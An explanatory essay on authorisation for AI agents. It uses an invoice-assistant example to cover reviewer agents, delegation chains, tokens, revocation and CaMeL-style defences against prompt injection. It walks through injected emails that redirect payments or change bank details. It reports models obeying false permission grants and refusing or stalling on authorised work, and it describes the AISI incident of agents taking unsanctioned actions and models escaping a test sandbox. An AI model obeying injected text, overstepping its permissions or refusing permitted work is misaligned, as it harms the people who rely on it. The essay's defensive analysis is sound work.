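Many of the other failures seem to be the reverse of the force-push mistake. In an audit of 500 failures on authorised requests, 22% were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the material, such as personnel data, without mentioning whether the user had permission. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorisation was missing when the software had not reported this. Results also varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones, while GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of unauthorised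 requests and completed between 33% and 61% of authorised ones.

Models can also mistake a false claim of permission for actual permission. When the researchers put a false source label or scope grant inside a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false grants. A scope statement for the invoice assistant would therefore need to come through a channel that a supplier's email can't imitate.

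### Applying a grant or making one

These results suggest that a reviewer can apply a permission fairly well once somebody has stated it. They do not show that the reviewer's approval is itself a permission. OpenAI describes Auto-review in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

One reason to distinguish a reviewer's approval from authorisation is that the reviewer's accuracy is only meaningful if something else determines what is permitted. Yang and colleagues could count misses because they had an answer key. If the reviewer's approval were enough to authorise an action, its miss rate would be zero by definition.

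Another reason is that predicting what somebody wants is different from having their permission. A reviewer might correctly predict that the office manager would agree to pay the £1,480, but the manager has not agreed yet and may not be entitled to. Zhang and colleagues quote the American Law Institute's definition of agency, under which the relationship begins when a principal "manifests assent" to another person acting on their behalf. On that definition, a good guess about what the principal would say is not enough. (The definition concerns people, and it's not clear how far the law extends it to software.)

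A reasonable objection is that a company could give a reviewer agent the authority to approve payments within set limits. The reviewer's approval would then be the company's permission, and not only a prediction of what the manager wants. Organisations often delegate decisions to people in this way. If a company lets a finance officer approve bills of up to £5,000, for example, nobody has to ask the directors about each bill.

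I think this objection is right, but the permission still comes from the company. The company can appoint the reviewer to decide only what the company itself is entitled to decide. The gym member whose assistant removed another customer from a waiting list could not have solved the problem by appointing a reviewer, because the member had no right to decide whether to remove that customer.

It also matters whether anyone has actually appointed the reviewer. Claude Code shows users a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default. A user who then carries on working has arguably accepted the reviewer, but on terms that Anthropic wrote and the user may never have read. That may be good enough for editing a personal project, but it's a weak basis for saying that a company has authorised a payment.

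### What an appointment has to specify

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, start from a NIST model in which authorisation depends on who is asking, what they want to do, what it would affect and the environment. They gave coding agents vague versions of 69 kinds of task, leaving unclear the action, the target or how much damage could result. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. A reviewer agent given equally vague instructions would have to guess at the same things.

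An appointment also has to last and be possible to end. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds the purpose of a grant and how many times an agent may pass it on, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds a way to withdraw it promptly. For the invoice company, the terms might look like this:

| What the terms settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment | The finance director |
| Action | Paying an invoice, but not changing a supplier's details |
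| Target | Suppliers on the approved list, at the account numbers on record |
| Conditions | Bills of up to £2,000, for goods that arrived intact |
| What the reviewer may never approve | Payment to a new account, whoever asks |
| What happens in doubtful cases | The reviewer asks the office manager before any money moves |
| Passing the role on | Not allowed |
| End | 31 December, or as soon as the finance director withdraws it |

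Claude Code's settings already cover some of this. An organisation can list actions that the classifier must always block, actions that it may allow only if the user names them specifically or an exception applies, and the exceptions. It can also list the servers and services it trusts. The classifier ignores such rules when they are stored in a project's own files, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions. But a developer can add a personal exception that overrides one of the organisation's conditional blocks. A limit that the finance director intends to be firm therefore has to go on the always-block list or, better, in a rule that software applies before the classifier decides.

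The wording of the rules also affects how well a reviewer applies them. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 23 models on rules such as whether a command permanently deletes data, first with one-sentence definitions and then with examples of what each rule did and did not cover. With the examples, one leading model's miss rate fell from 10.7% to 1.8%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that makes this kind of checker, and the test used synthetic actions. It measured only whether models could match an action to a rule, not whether they could recognise consent. The results still support adding a few examples of difficult invoices to the terms.

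Zhang and colleagues' tests give some support to the instruction to ask in doubtful cases. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Agents may have chosen to ask on different kinds of tasks, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The terms should also state that a low risk of harm does not make up for missing permission, since Codex's reviewer made that mistake even when it had been given the scope.

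Under the terms in the table, the £1,480 bill for the broken goods is within the reviewer's spending limit but does not meet the condition that the goods arrived intact. The reviewer can apply that condition only if someone has recorded the damage where the reviewer can read it. If the terms had covered every bill under £2,000 from an approved supplier, the reviewer could have approved the payment and the company would have authorised it, even though the manager was holding it back.

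## How permission passes from a person through a chain of agents

The finance director's terms protect the company only if they still apply when the finance sub-agent asks the bank to pay. A limit can be lost at any handoff.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, describe a chain with five links.

| Link | At the invoice company | Its part in a payment |
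|---|---|---|
| Person | Office manager | Makes the request |
| Operating organisation | The company | Sets policy and issues credentials |
| Orchestrator | The assistant | Divides the task and decides what to pass on |
| Sub-agent | The finance sub-agent | Asks for the payment |
| Tool | The bank's payment service | Moves the money |

The person and the organisation limit each other. The company can forbid something the manager asks for, and the manager may have no right to use a tool that the company has connected to the assistant.

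Surapani and colleagues separate the path of permission from the path of information. Permission runs from the manager towards the bank, but information also runs the other way, because the mailbox tool returns text to the assistant, including any text a fraudster has put there. An email can therefore influence a payment even though it has no place in the chain of permission.

### Permission that can shrink but not grow

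Delegation is safe when nobody can pass on more permission than they hold. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) writes this rule as Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent), meaning that the set of actions the child may take is a subset of those the parent may take. If the rule holds at every handoff, it holds for the whole chain, because a subset of a subset is also a subset. The last agent can therefore take only actions that every grant above it allows.

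Suppose the manager asks which invoices are due this week and whether the account can cover them. The assistant asks the finance sub-agent for the balance, but by mistake also gives it permission to make payments.

| Grant | Read invoices | Read the balance | Pay a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager to assistant, for this request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant to finance sub-agent | No | Yes | Yes |
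| In every grant | No | Yes | No |

In set notation, {invoices, balance, pay} ∩ {invoices, balance} ∩ {balance, pay} = {balance}. The assistant's mistake has no effect, because the manager's grant did not include paying.

Limits on amounts, suppliers and dates combine in the same way. If three grants allow payments of up to £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, the usable limit is £2,000. If one grant covers suppliers A and B and another covers B and C, only B is allowed. The earliest expiry date applies.

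Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, built an intersection of this kind into an access-control system. An agent can open a document only if somebody who may open it has delegated to the agent, directly or through an unbroken chain of other agents, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. They proved that the system admits an agent only when both conditions hold. On synthetic data with up to 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest test, the agent rules about doubled the average check time, because a few checks were slow.

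The proof guarantees that someone with access has delegated to the agent, but not that this person made the current request. That guarantee is not enough when several people share an agent. If the office manager and the finance director both delegate to one finance sub-agent, the sub-agent could pass the check using the director's access while working for the manager.

### A program that served two masters

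Security engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

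The compiler held two permissions, one from the customer meant for the output file and one from Tymshare meant for the statistics. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, which it was. The compiler had no way to specify which permission it was using.

Hardy explains that a check on file names would not have solved this, because the billing file was not the only sensitive file in the directory and some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. The engineers tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two permissions, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, which is a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have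 one for that file.

The story also shows that a plain intersection of permissions can be too strict. The compiler needed to write statistics to a file that customers could not change, just as the finance sub-agent may need to write to a payment log that the manager cannot edit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lets an agent exceed the grant it received only if it has independent authority to do so. The finance sub-agent could then use its own permission to write to the log, but would still need the manager's permission to make the payment.

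### How a read-only request becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar failure in an agent that summarises invoices. In the running example, the office manager asks only which bills are due. The assistant opens the fraudster's email, follows the hidden line and tells the finance sub-agent to pay £1,480 to the new account. It doesn't mention that the manager's request covered only reading. The finance sub-agent then sends the payment order with its own valid credential, and the bank pays.

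The bank's software has followed its rules. It recognises the credential, which covers payments of this size. The payment order doesn't show what the manager asked for or that the instruction came from an email.

Even without a fraudster, the assistant could drop the limit because it assumes that a bill that is due should be paid, as it did with the broken goods. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that this problem would remain even if no agent obeyed an injected instruction. Tallam describes two such failures on a company's live AI platform, neither involving an attacker. In one, software failed to tie a user's session to a workspace and silently gave the session wider access instead. In the other, the platform reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace although the step that applied the restriction had failed. Engineers fixed both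 by making the request fail whenever the software could not establish the limit. These two cases from one platform show that ordinary error handling can widen a permission, but not how common such failures are.

Suppose the company adds a reviewer agent between the finance sub-agent and the bank. The reviewer reads the instruction, finds that the supplier is real and the amount plausible, and approves the payment. The manager granted only permission to read, so the intersection of permissions along the chain still excludes the payment. The reviewer has only judged that the payment looks right, and further approvals would not add permission to pay.

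The company could have given the reviewer its own authority to approve payments, as in the finance director's terms. That grant, rather than the manager's request, would then authorize the payment. But a reviewer that uses this authority to approve payments on any plausible instruction is a confused deputy.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Gradient Institute researchers wrote for the Australian government, argues that language models are particularly prone to this failure because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. It also warns of a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches another agent that has it. It advises treating a message from another agent as a request and never as proof of authorisation.

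### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

The bank can apply the manager's limit only if the payment order includes it. The first step is to give agents separate identities. The Gradient Institute researchers recommend that each running agent have a lasting identifier, distinct even from that of another copy of the same model, and a named person who is accountable for the agent. Agents should not share credentials or borrow those of the people they work for. A separate identity lets the company limit or cut off one agent without affecting the others, but it does not show whose request the agent is carrying out.

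South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose credentials that show this. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people allow one application to use their data in another, and OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in. It uses three tokens, which are small digital records that a service can verify:

| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
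| User ID token | The person's identity, as in an ordinary sign-in |
| Agent ID token | The agent's identity, and possibly its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The person's signed permission for this agent, with references to the other two tokens, any limits and an expiry time |

With these tokens, the bank's software could confirm that the finance sub-agent is acting for the office manager and is allowed only to read the balance. It could then refuse the payment without interpreting the email or the assistant's message.

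The tokens are only as useful as the limits people write into them. Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical OAuth permission, such as one to read files, does not specify which files, for what purpose or when the task ends. South and colleagues advise against relying on plain language to set these limits, because the meaning of terms such as "sensitive data" can vary with context. They recommend having a language model translate the person's wishes into a structured rule, which the person corrects and approves before ordinary software enforces it. Such a rule could let an agent read and change a project's folders but not the financial ones.

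Structured rules work well for folders and accounts, which can be listed, but less well for open-ended tasks, because nobody can list every step in advance. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models translate a user's wishes into these rules, and a user who is tired of approving requests may not notice a mistake.

Permission is harder to pass through a chain of agents. Ibrahim and Li object to nested tokens because each further handoff wraps another token around the last, and a token's contents stay the same after issue even if circumstances change. Their own system checks current relationships each time an agent asks for access. This handles changes better, but the agents and the services they use must all rely on one central authority.

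### Grants that an agent can narrow but not widen

Some tokens let an agent pass on part of its permission without going back to the person. Surapani and colleagues describe one kind, called macaroons, to which any holder can add restrictions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes macaroons as the direct ancestor of its design for agents.

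Macaroons rely on a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the bank issues a token with a code, c₀, computed from a secret key. The assistant adds the restriction "read the balance only" and computes a new code, c₁, from c₀ and those words. It gives the finance sub-agent the restriction and c₁, but not c₀. The sub-agent can add "until 5 pm" and compute c₂ in the same way. It can't remove the assistant's restriction, because that would require c₀, which it can't work out from c₁. When the token comes back, the bank repeats the calculation with its secret key and accepts the token only if the result matches the token's final code.

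In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates signs the new grant of permission. The software that checks a grant works back from the last agent to the original issuer, confirming at every step that the signature is genuine, that the grant is no wider than the one above it, and that nobody has revoked it. It repeats these checks instead of relying on an earlier result. *InterSAGE* (2026) adds a maximum number of handoffs and requires each grant to expire no later than the one it came from.

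These checks are probably fast enough to be practical. Tallam cites a similar design by Prakash that checked a grant in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Getting the design adopted is harder, because a restriction works only if the bank's software can interpret it.

Narrowing also doesn't ensure that an agent passes on the right part of its permission. Suppose this time the manager does ask the assistant to pay the week's bills, which gives it permission to make payments. The fraudster's email could lead the assistant to sign a narrow grant to pay £1,480 to one account today. Every signature would be genuine, and every grant would be narrower than the one above it. The chain would stop this payment only if the manager's grant had named the approved accounts.

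Ibrahim and Li's example of a team of coding agents has the same limitation. A malicious instruction in a design document cannot give the agent that reads it permission to change the code. But the coordinating agent can delegate that permission, so if the document misleads the coordinating agent, the change could still go through with a valid chain of grants. Signed grants therefore limit the damage a misled agent can do to what its existing permissions allow, which is a good reason to give the coordinating agent as few permissions as possible.

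### When permission ends during a task

Permission to make a payment may be valid on Monday but not on Friday, when an agent sends the payment. Tallam distinguishes three times when software can check permission. A check at the start of a task misses any later change. A check at each access catches changes but can leave a task half finished. A check before the system delivers its results can keep a report from an unauthorized reader, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

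*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues for checking authorisation when an action takes effect. When the owner changed without the agents being told, all five models tested mostly completed their tasks by taking actions that were no longer authorised. Telling the agents about the change helped them comply. The check added at most 0.63 milliseconds to a typical request, compared with ordinary authorisation.

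Many systems instead wait for a token to expire. Tallam cites work by Parakhin showing why this works badly for fast agents. After somebody withdraws permission, the number of actions an agent can still take is its speed multiplied by the time left on its token. An agent that makes two requests a second with five minutes left on its token can make 600 more. If the agent also has to renew the token after ten uses, it can make at most ten more, however fast it works.

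Telling an agent to stop does not reliably prevent its actions from taking effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used programs for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the program reported the run cancelled.

The five programs that ask for approval before an action runs had a similar flaw, because the pause didn't stop other actions in the same step. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment that needs approval and, in the same step, an email telling the supplier that the money is coming. The email goes out while the payment waits, and rejecting the payment cannot recall it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that depended on the approval did.

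How often this matters depends on how agents plan. On ten tasks that Khan wrote to allow such combinations, GPT-4o produced them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear, but an attacker could trigger it with injected text.

Even a working stop command may not reach everything the agent started. If the assistant has already placed Friday's payment in the bank's queue, the payment can go through without the assistant. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that a task has ended are not enough.

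| Sign that the task has ended | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system confirms a cancellation | It accepted or attempted the request | A queued payment goes out |
| The assistant's process ends | That process has stopped | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs carry on |
| The token stops working | Services that check this token refuse it | Tokens derived from it still work, as do jobs a service has already accepted |

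Researchers tested three ways of stopping an action that a worker process had already scheduled. Cancelling the task did not stop it in either of two runs. Retiring the original permission, so that nobody could issue new grants from it, did not stop it in the one run they tried. When they also made the service that performs the action refuse anything based on the old permission, the service blocked the action in both runs, and also after a restart. The tests covered a handful of simulated actions on one machine with no outside service, so they show that the mechanism can work but don't measure how often it would fail at a real bank.

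This last check works only on actions the service has not yet accepted, so it can't recover money that has already left. Some services also provide no way to see what is still in their queues. When that happens, Zhu and Wang's system reports the outcome as undetermined instead of assuming that everything has stopped. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* similarly calls for a record of what finished before permission was withdrawn and what may still happen.

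### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

If the assistant crashes after giving the finance sub-agent a job, the sub-agent may keep working unsupervised. The Gradient Institute researchers recommend that an orchestrator tell its sub-agents to stop when it shuts down. A crashed orchestrator can't send that message, so the researchers also recommend time limits on sub-agents and caps on how many can run and on the resources they can use.

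InterSAGE requires a sub-agent's permission to expire when its parent's permission does. This helps, but the rule doesn't end the sub-agent's permission if the parent stops running early. If the assistant has permission for an hour and crashes after five minutes, the finance sub-agent could continue for another 55 minutes.

InterSAGE can also revoke the assistant's credential, which cancels every credential derived from it. This is simple when each sub-agent works for one supervisor. But if the finance sub-agent also pays wages for the payroll manager, shutting it down because the office manager withdrew a request would stop the wages too. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes a single link in the chain and leaves an agent active if it still has permission by another route.

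The office manager's cancelled payment might still be in the finance sub-agent's list, and the sub-agent could wrongly make it because it still has permission to pay wages. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang require each pending job to carry a record of the permission it relies on. A job can continue under a different permission only if that permission covers the job on its own and the system records the change. The payroll manager's grant covers only wages, so the sub-agent could not use it to pay a supplier.

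### Permitted steps with an unpermitted result

The checks described so far look at one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes violations that are visible in a single action, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from cumulative ones that are visible only alongside earlier actions. Suppose the finance director lets the assistant pay up to £2,000 at a time, and it settles a £6,000 bill in three payments of £2,000. Each payment is within the limit, so an approver who saw only the amount and destination of the third would not notice the problem without knowing about the first two.

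Delegation can cause the same problem even if no agent splits a payment. Suppose the assistant may spend £5,000 in total and gives each of three sub-agents a limit of £5,000. No sub-agent may spend more than the assistant, but together they can spend £15,000. The rule that permission can only shrink stops sub-agents from gaining new kinds of action, but it doesn't keep combined quantities, such as total spending, within the original limit. That requires dividing the £5,000 among the sub-agents or having all three draw on one running total.

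Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one. The assistant may be allowed to read the company's contracts and to email suppliers, but not to tell one supplier what another charges. Tallam cites an attack that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking subtasks and that succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The subtasks can also go to different agents, none of which sees the whole request.

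*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) shows that some violations can't be detected from even a complete record of one run. Suppose a supplier asks when it will be paid, and the assistant, which has read the company's bank balance, answers "on Friday". This seems harmless, but if the assistant would have answered "next month" with a lower balance, the reply reveals something about the company's finances. Detecting this requires comparing two runs in which only the balance differs.

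Software can catch many forbidden combinations of actions if it keeps a history of what agents have read, sent and spent. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found that all three versions of its checker could judge single actions when they had the relevant facts. When the researchers removed the rules connecting where information came from with where it was going, one type of checker still judged single actions correctly but failed on forbidden combinations. The rules ran quickly, but writing them, including the exceptions for legitimate work, took more effort.

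Somebody therefore has to decide which combinations matter. A cap on total spending per supplier is easy to state and would stop the three £2,000 payments. Tallam thinks there is still no general way to decide whether a combined result is permitted, partly because nobody can specify in advance everything a language model might infer from several documents.

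## Limits enforced by ordinary software instead of by another agent

A cap on spending per supplier protects the company only if something blocks payments that would exceed it. An enforcement point can do this without judging anyone's intentions. When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary software checks it against fixed rules, and the call runs only if it satisfies all of them.

### One rule and two payments

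Suppose the finance director turns the reviewer's terms into a payment rule. At 10 am the office manager approves this week's bills and asks the assistant to pay them. The finance sub-agent then proposes two payments, one to a genuine supplier and one that follows the hidden instruction in the fraudster's email.

| Test | Rule | Genuine payment | Fraudster's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The finance sub-agent, acting for the office manager | Pass | Pass |
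| Action | Paying an invoice | Pass | Pass |
| Target | The account on record for an approved supplier | Pass | Fail: the account is not on record |
| Amount | Up to £2,000 | Pass (£1,480) | Pass (£1,480) |
| Time | Within 24 hours of the manager's approval | Pass (10:20 am) | Pass (10:21 am) |
| Result | Every test must pass | The bank pays | The software refuses |

The rule would also stop the £14,800 misreading, but not a misreading of £1,480 as £1,840.

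The facts that the software checks must come from outside the agents, as must the record of an approval. He and Yu built an enforcement point for cloud servers that checks each agent's proposal against the system's real state. In their tests, policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals, and a second check, which compared each proposal with the agent's stated reasons, caught the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

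The agent must also be unable to bypass the software. The finance sub-agent has so far held the bank credentials, so it could skip the rule by calling the bank directly. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a design in which only a separate program, the executor, can perform outside actions. Each approval covers one exact request. Software computes a code from the caller, the recipient and the other details, using a secret key that the agent doesn't have. The executor recomputes the code just before acting. If the agent has changed the recipient since the approval, the codes differ and the executor refuses the request. It also refuses approvals that have expired or already been used, so a replacement agent could not pay a bill twice with one approval.

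Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the data an agent reads. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without protection and 0.6% with SecureClaw. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. SecureClaw checks the agent's actions and also keeps private data away from it, so the checks may not explain the whole drop in successful attacks.

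*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that when several agents share a limit, software must check what remains and reserve it in a single step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each see £2,000 left and both spend it.

### When an agent can do more than it may

A payment rule limits only payments. An agent's sandbox and other permissions determine what else it can do, and they may allow much more than its task requires.

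In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents taking unsanctioned actions while it was testing how well they could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

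No agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and some task instructions were faulty, so the figures are not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The tests still show that an agent can do things nobody permitted without leaving a working sandbox. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block such actions during a test.

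Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure and distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, describes a containment failure from the same month, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the software that controlled the only way out. A stronger sandbox helps against containment failures, but preventing authority failures requires narrower permissions.

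### Giving each agent only what its task needs

Security engineers call this principle least privilege. Alhindi tested it by running agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel mathematically proven to enforce its access rules in certain configurations. The proofs did not cover the prototype, which ran in an emulator. The kernel let each agent call only the functions Alhindi had granted it.

On AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% when it could call only the functions its task needed. Without an attack, the agent completed 68% of tasks with every function and 58% with only the needed ones. With just 37 tasks, that drop could be chance or a real effect of the restriction. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions, and a company that sets permissions before it knows the task would probably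 have to grant more.

The 7% also depended on the model, which didn't always do what the attacker wanted. To test the permissions alone, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. The kernel stopped 73% of the attacks, and the other 27% used only functions that the task required. In the tests with the model, about half of the successful attacks used the payment function to pay the attacker. The kernel permitted that function and didn't restrict who could receive the money. The account test in the invoice company's rule would add that restriction.

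But the account test works only if the list of accounts is correct, as Alhindi showed with a team of agents much like the invoice assistant. One agent read suppliers' emails, a second checked invoices, a third approved payments and a fourth made them. A coordinator divided the work and could change the account numbers on record. Alhindi sent an email that appeared to come from a genuine supplier and included an instruction for any AI assistant to update the supplier's bank details.

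The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went missing, because the invoices were already approved for the old account. But the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the attacker, and an account test would have allowed it.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, reach private data, and change something or send information out. Every agent in the team obeyed this rule, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Alhindi's software traced where text could travel between the agents and found that emails and private data could both reach four agents that were able to act.

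Alhindi fixed this by replacing the agent that read emails with a small program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each one. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. This works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but it would not work for a team that has to summarise customers' letters.

### A planner that never reads the email

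Some agents need a language model to read untrusted text. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a design for these agents that uses two models. A planning model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees the untrusted text. A reading model reads that text and returns information from it, but cannot call tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this idea. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that its planning model writes the whole plan as a Python program before the system reads any outside data. If the manager asks the assistant to pay this week's bills, the program might do the following:

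1. Fetch the bills from the mailbox.
2. Ask the reading model for each bill's supplier, amount, due date and account number.
3. Pay each bill that is due this week.

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others, so the account number is still marked as coming from an email when it reaches the payment tool. Before the tool runs, a policy written for that tool checks the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The company could write a policy that denies any payment to an account number taken from an email.

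If the reading model obeys the hidden line and returns the fraudster's account number, the policy denies the payment because of the label. The hidden line also can't make the assistant forward the company's mail to the fraudster, because the plan has no such step. If the manager had asked only which bills were due, a correct plan would contain no payment for the email to redirect.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan. The text can still affect which of the planned steps run, so a false due date could get a bill paid early. The guarantee also doesn't cover the planning model's mistakes. If the model misreads a question about which bills are due as a request to pay them, it will write the payment into the plan.

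The task determines how much protection comes from the plan and how much from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that the plan would not normally contain. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attacker needed, so the defence had to come from labels and policies.

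### The cost in unfinished tasks

*ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its published results. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks, turning on the policies cut the completion rate roughly in half. The table compares CaMeL with Randori, their successor to it, when there was no attack.

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
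|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, policies on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Each figure comes from 16 tasks run three times, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop with CaMeL's policies is much larger, because some tasks require the agent to pay a bill described in a file, using an account number from that untrusted source.

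Randori handles these tasks by letting the planning model approve a particular use of untrusted data before it sees the data. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without advance approvals, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks (54.2% with MiMo-v2.5). Labels cannot resolve this case because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

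Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in CaMeL's labelling. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made CaMeL treat it as trusted. They used machine-checked proofs to rule out this kind of error in the software that runs Randori.

A system can also have a low attack rate because it fails to finish its work. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that when CaMeL used MiniMax-M2.7, much of its protection came from unfinished tasks. The model usually fetched the information and then stopped before doing what the user had asked.

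Stronger models seem to cope better with planning in advance. In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures came from tasks where the agent had to see some data before it could tell that another step was needed.

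That problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each click can have an unexpected result. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the planner write branches for situations that might arise. The resulting system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. However, attackers can exploit these branches. For example, if the plan includes a step to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it.

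### Why secure agents can form an insecure team

Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the team. For example, the assistant's plan might insert text from a bill into a message to the finance sub-agent. The assistant's planning model never sees that text, but the finance sub-agent treats the message as its user's request, so its own planning model reads the line hidden in the bill as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out a similar attack on a team that handled job applications. They also proved that any team of this kind has the weakness if it has a source of untrusted data and its agents can use one tool's output in a call to another.

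The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data that the receiving planner can't read. The instruction might be "pay the attached bill", with the supplier, amount and account number in the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool.

They tested the remedy on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attacks on each model. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the average completion rate was 3.2 points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL on each agent.

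Results varied widely between the models in this average. Without any protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can show little or no improvement for the newest models. The case for multi-CaMeL rests on its guarantee, which also covers untried attacks. Because these tests ran without policies, the guarantee protected against added steps but not against false values in the plan's existing steps.

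### Where fixed rules fall short

Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's protection depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. A correct policy can also become wrong even if nobody edits it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same, so the old policy would still allow the call. As in a chain of agents, a limit can also be lost before it reaches the software that enforces it, for example if permission to send one summary to one person becomes a general permission to send mail.

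Making the rules stricter does not solve these problems. The strictest rule would forbid untrusted text from influencing what an agent does in any way. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers this too strict for a useful agent. Under such a rule, the invoice assistant could not even take an amount from a bill. Dongol instead compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure in this sense if it leaks only what the imaginary version would also leak.

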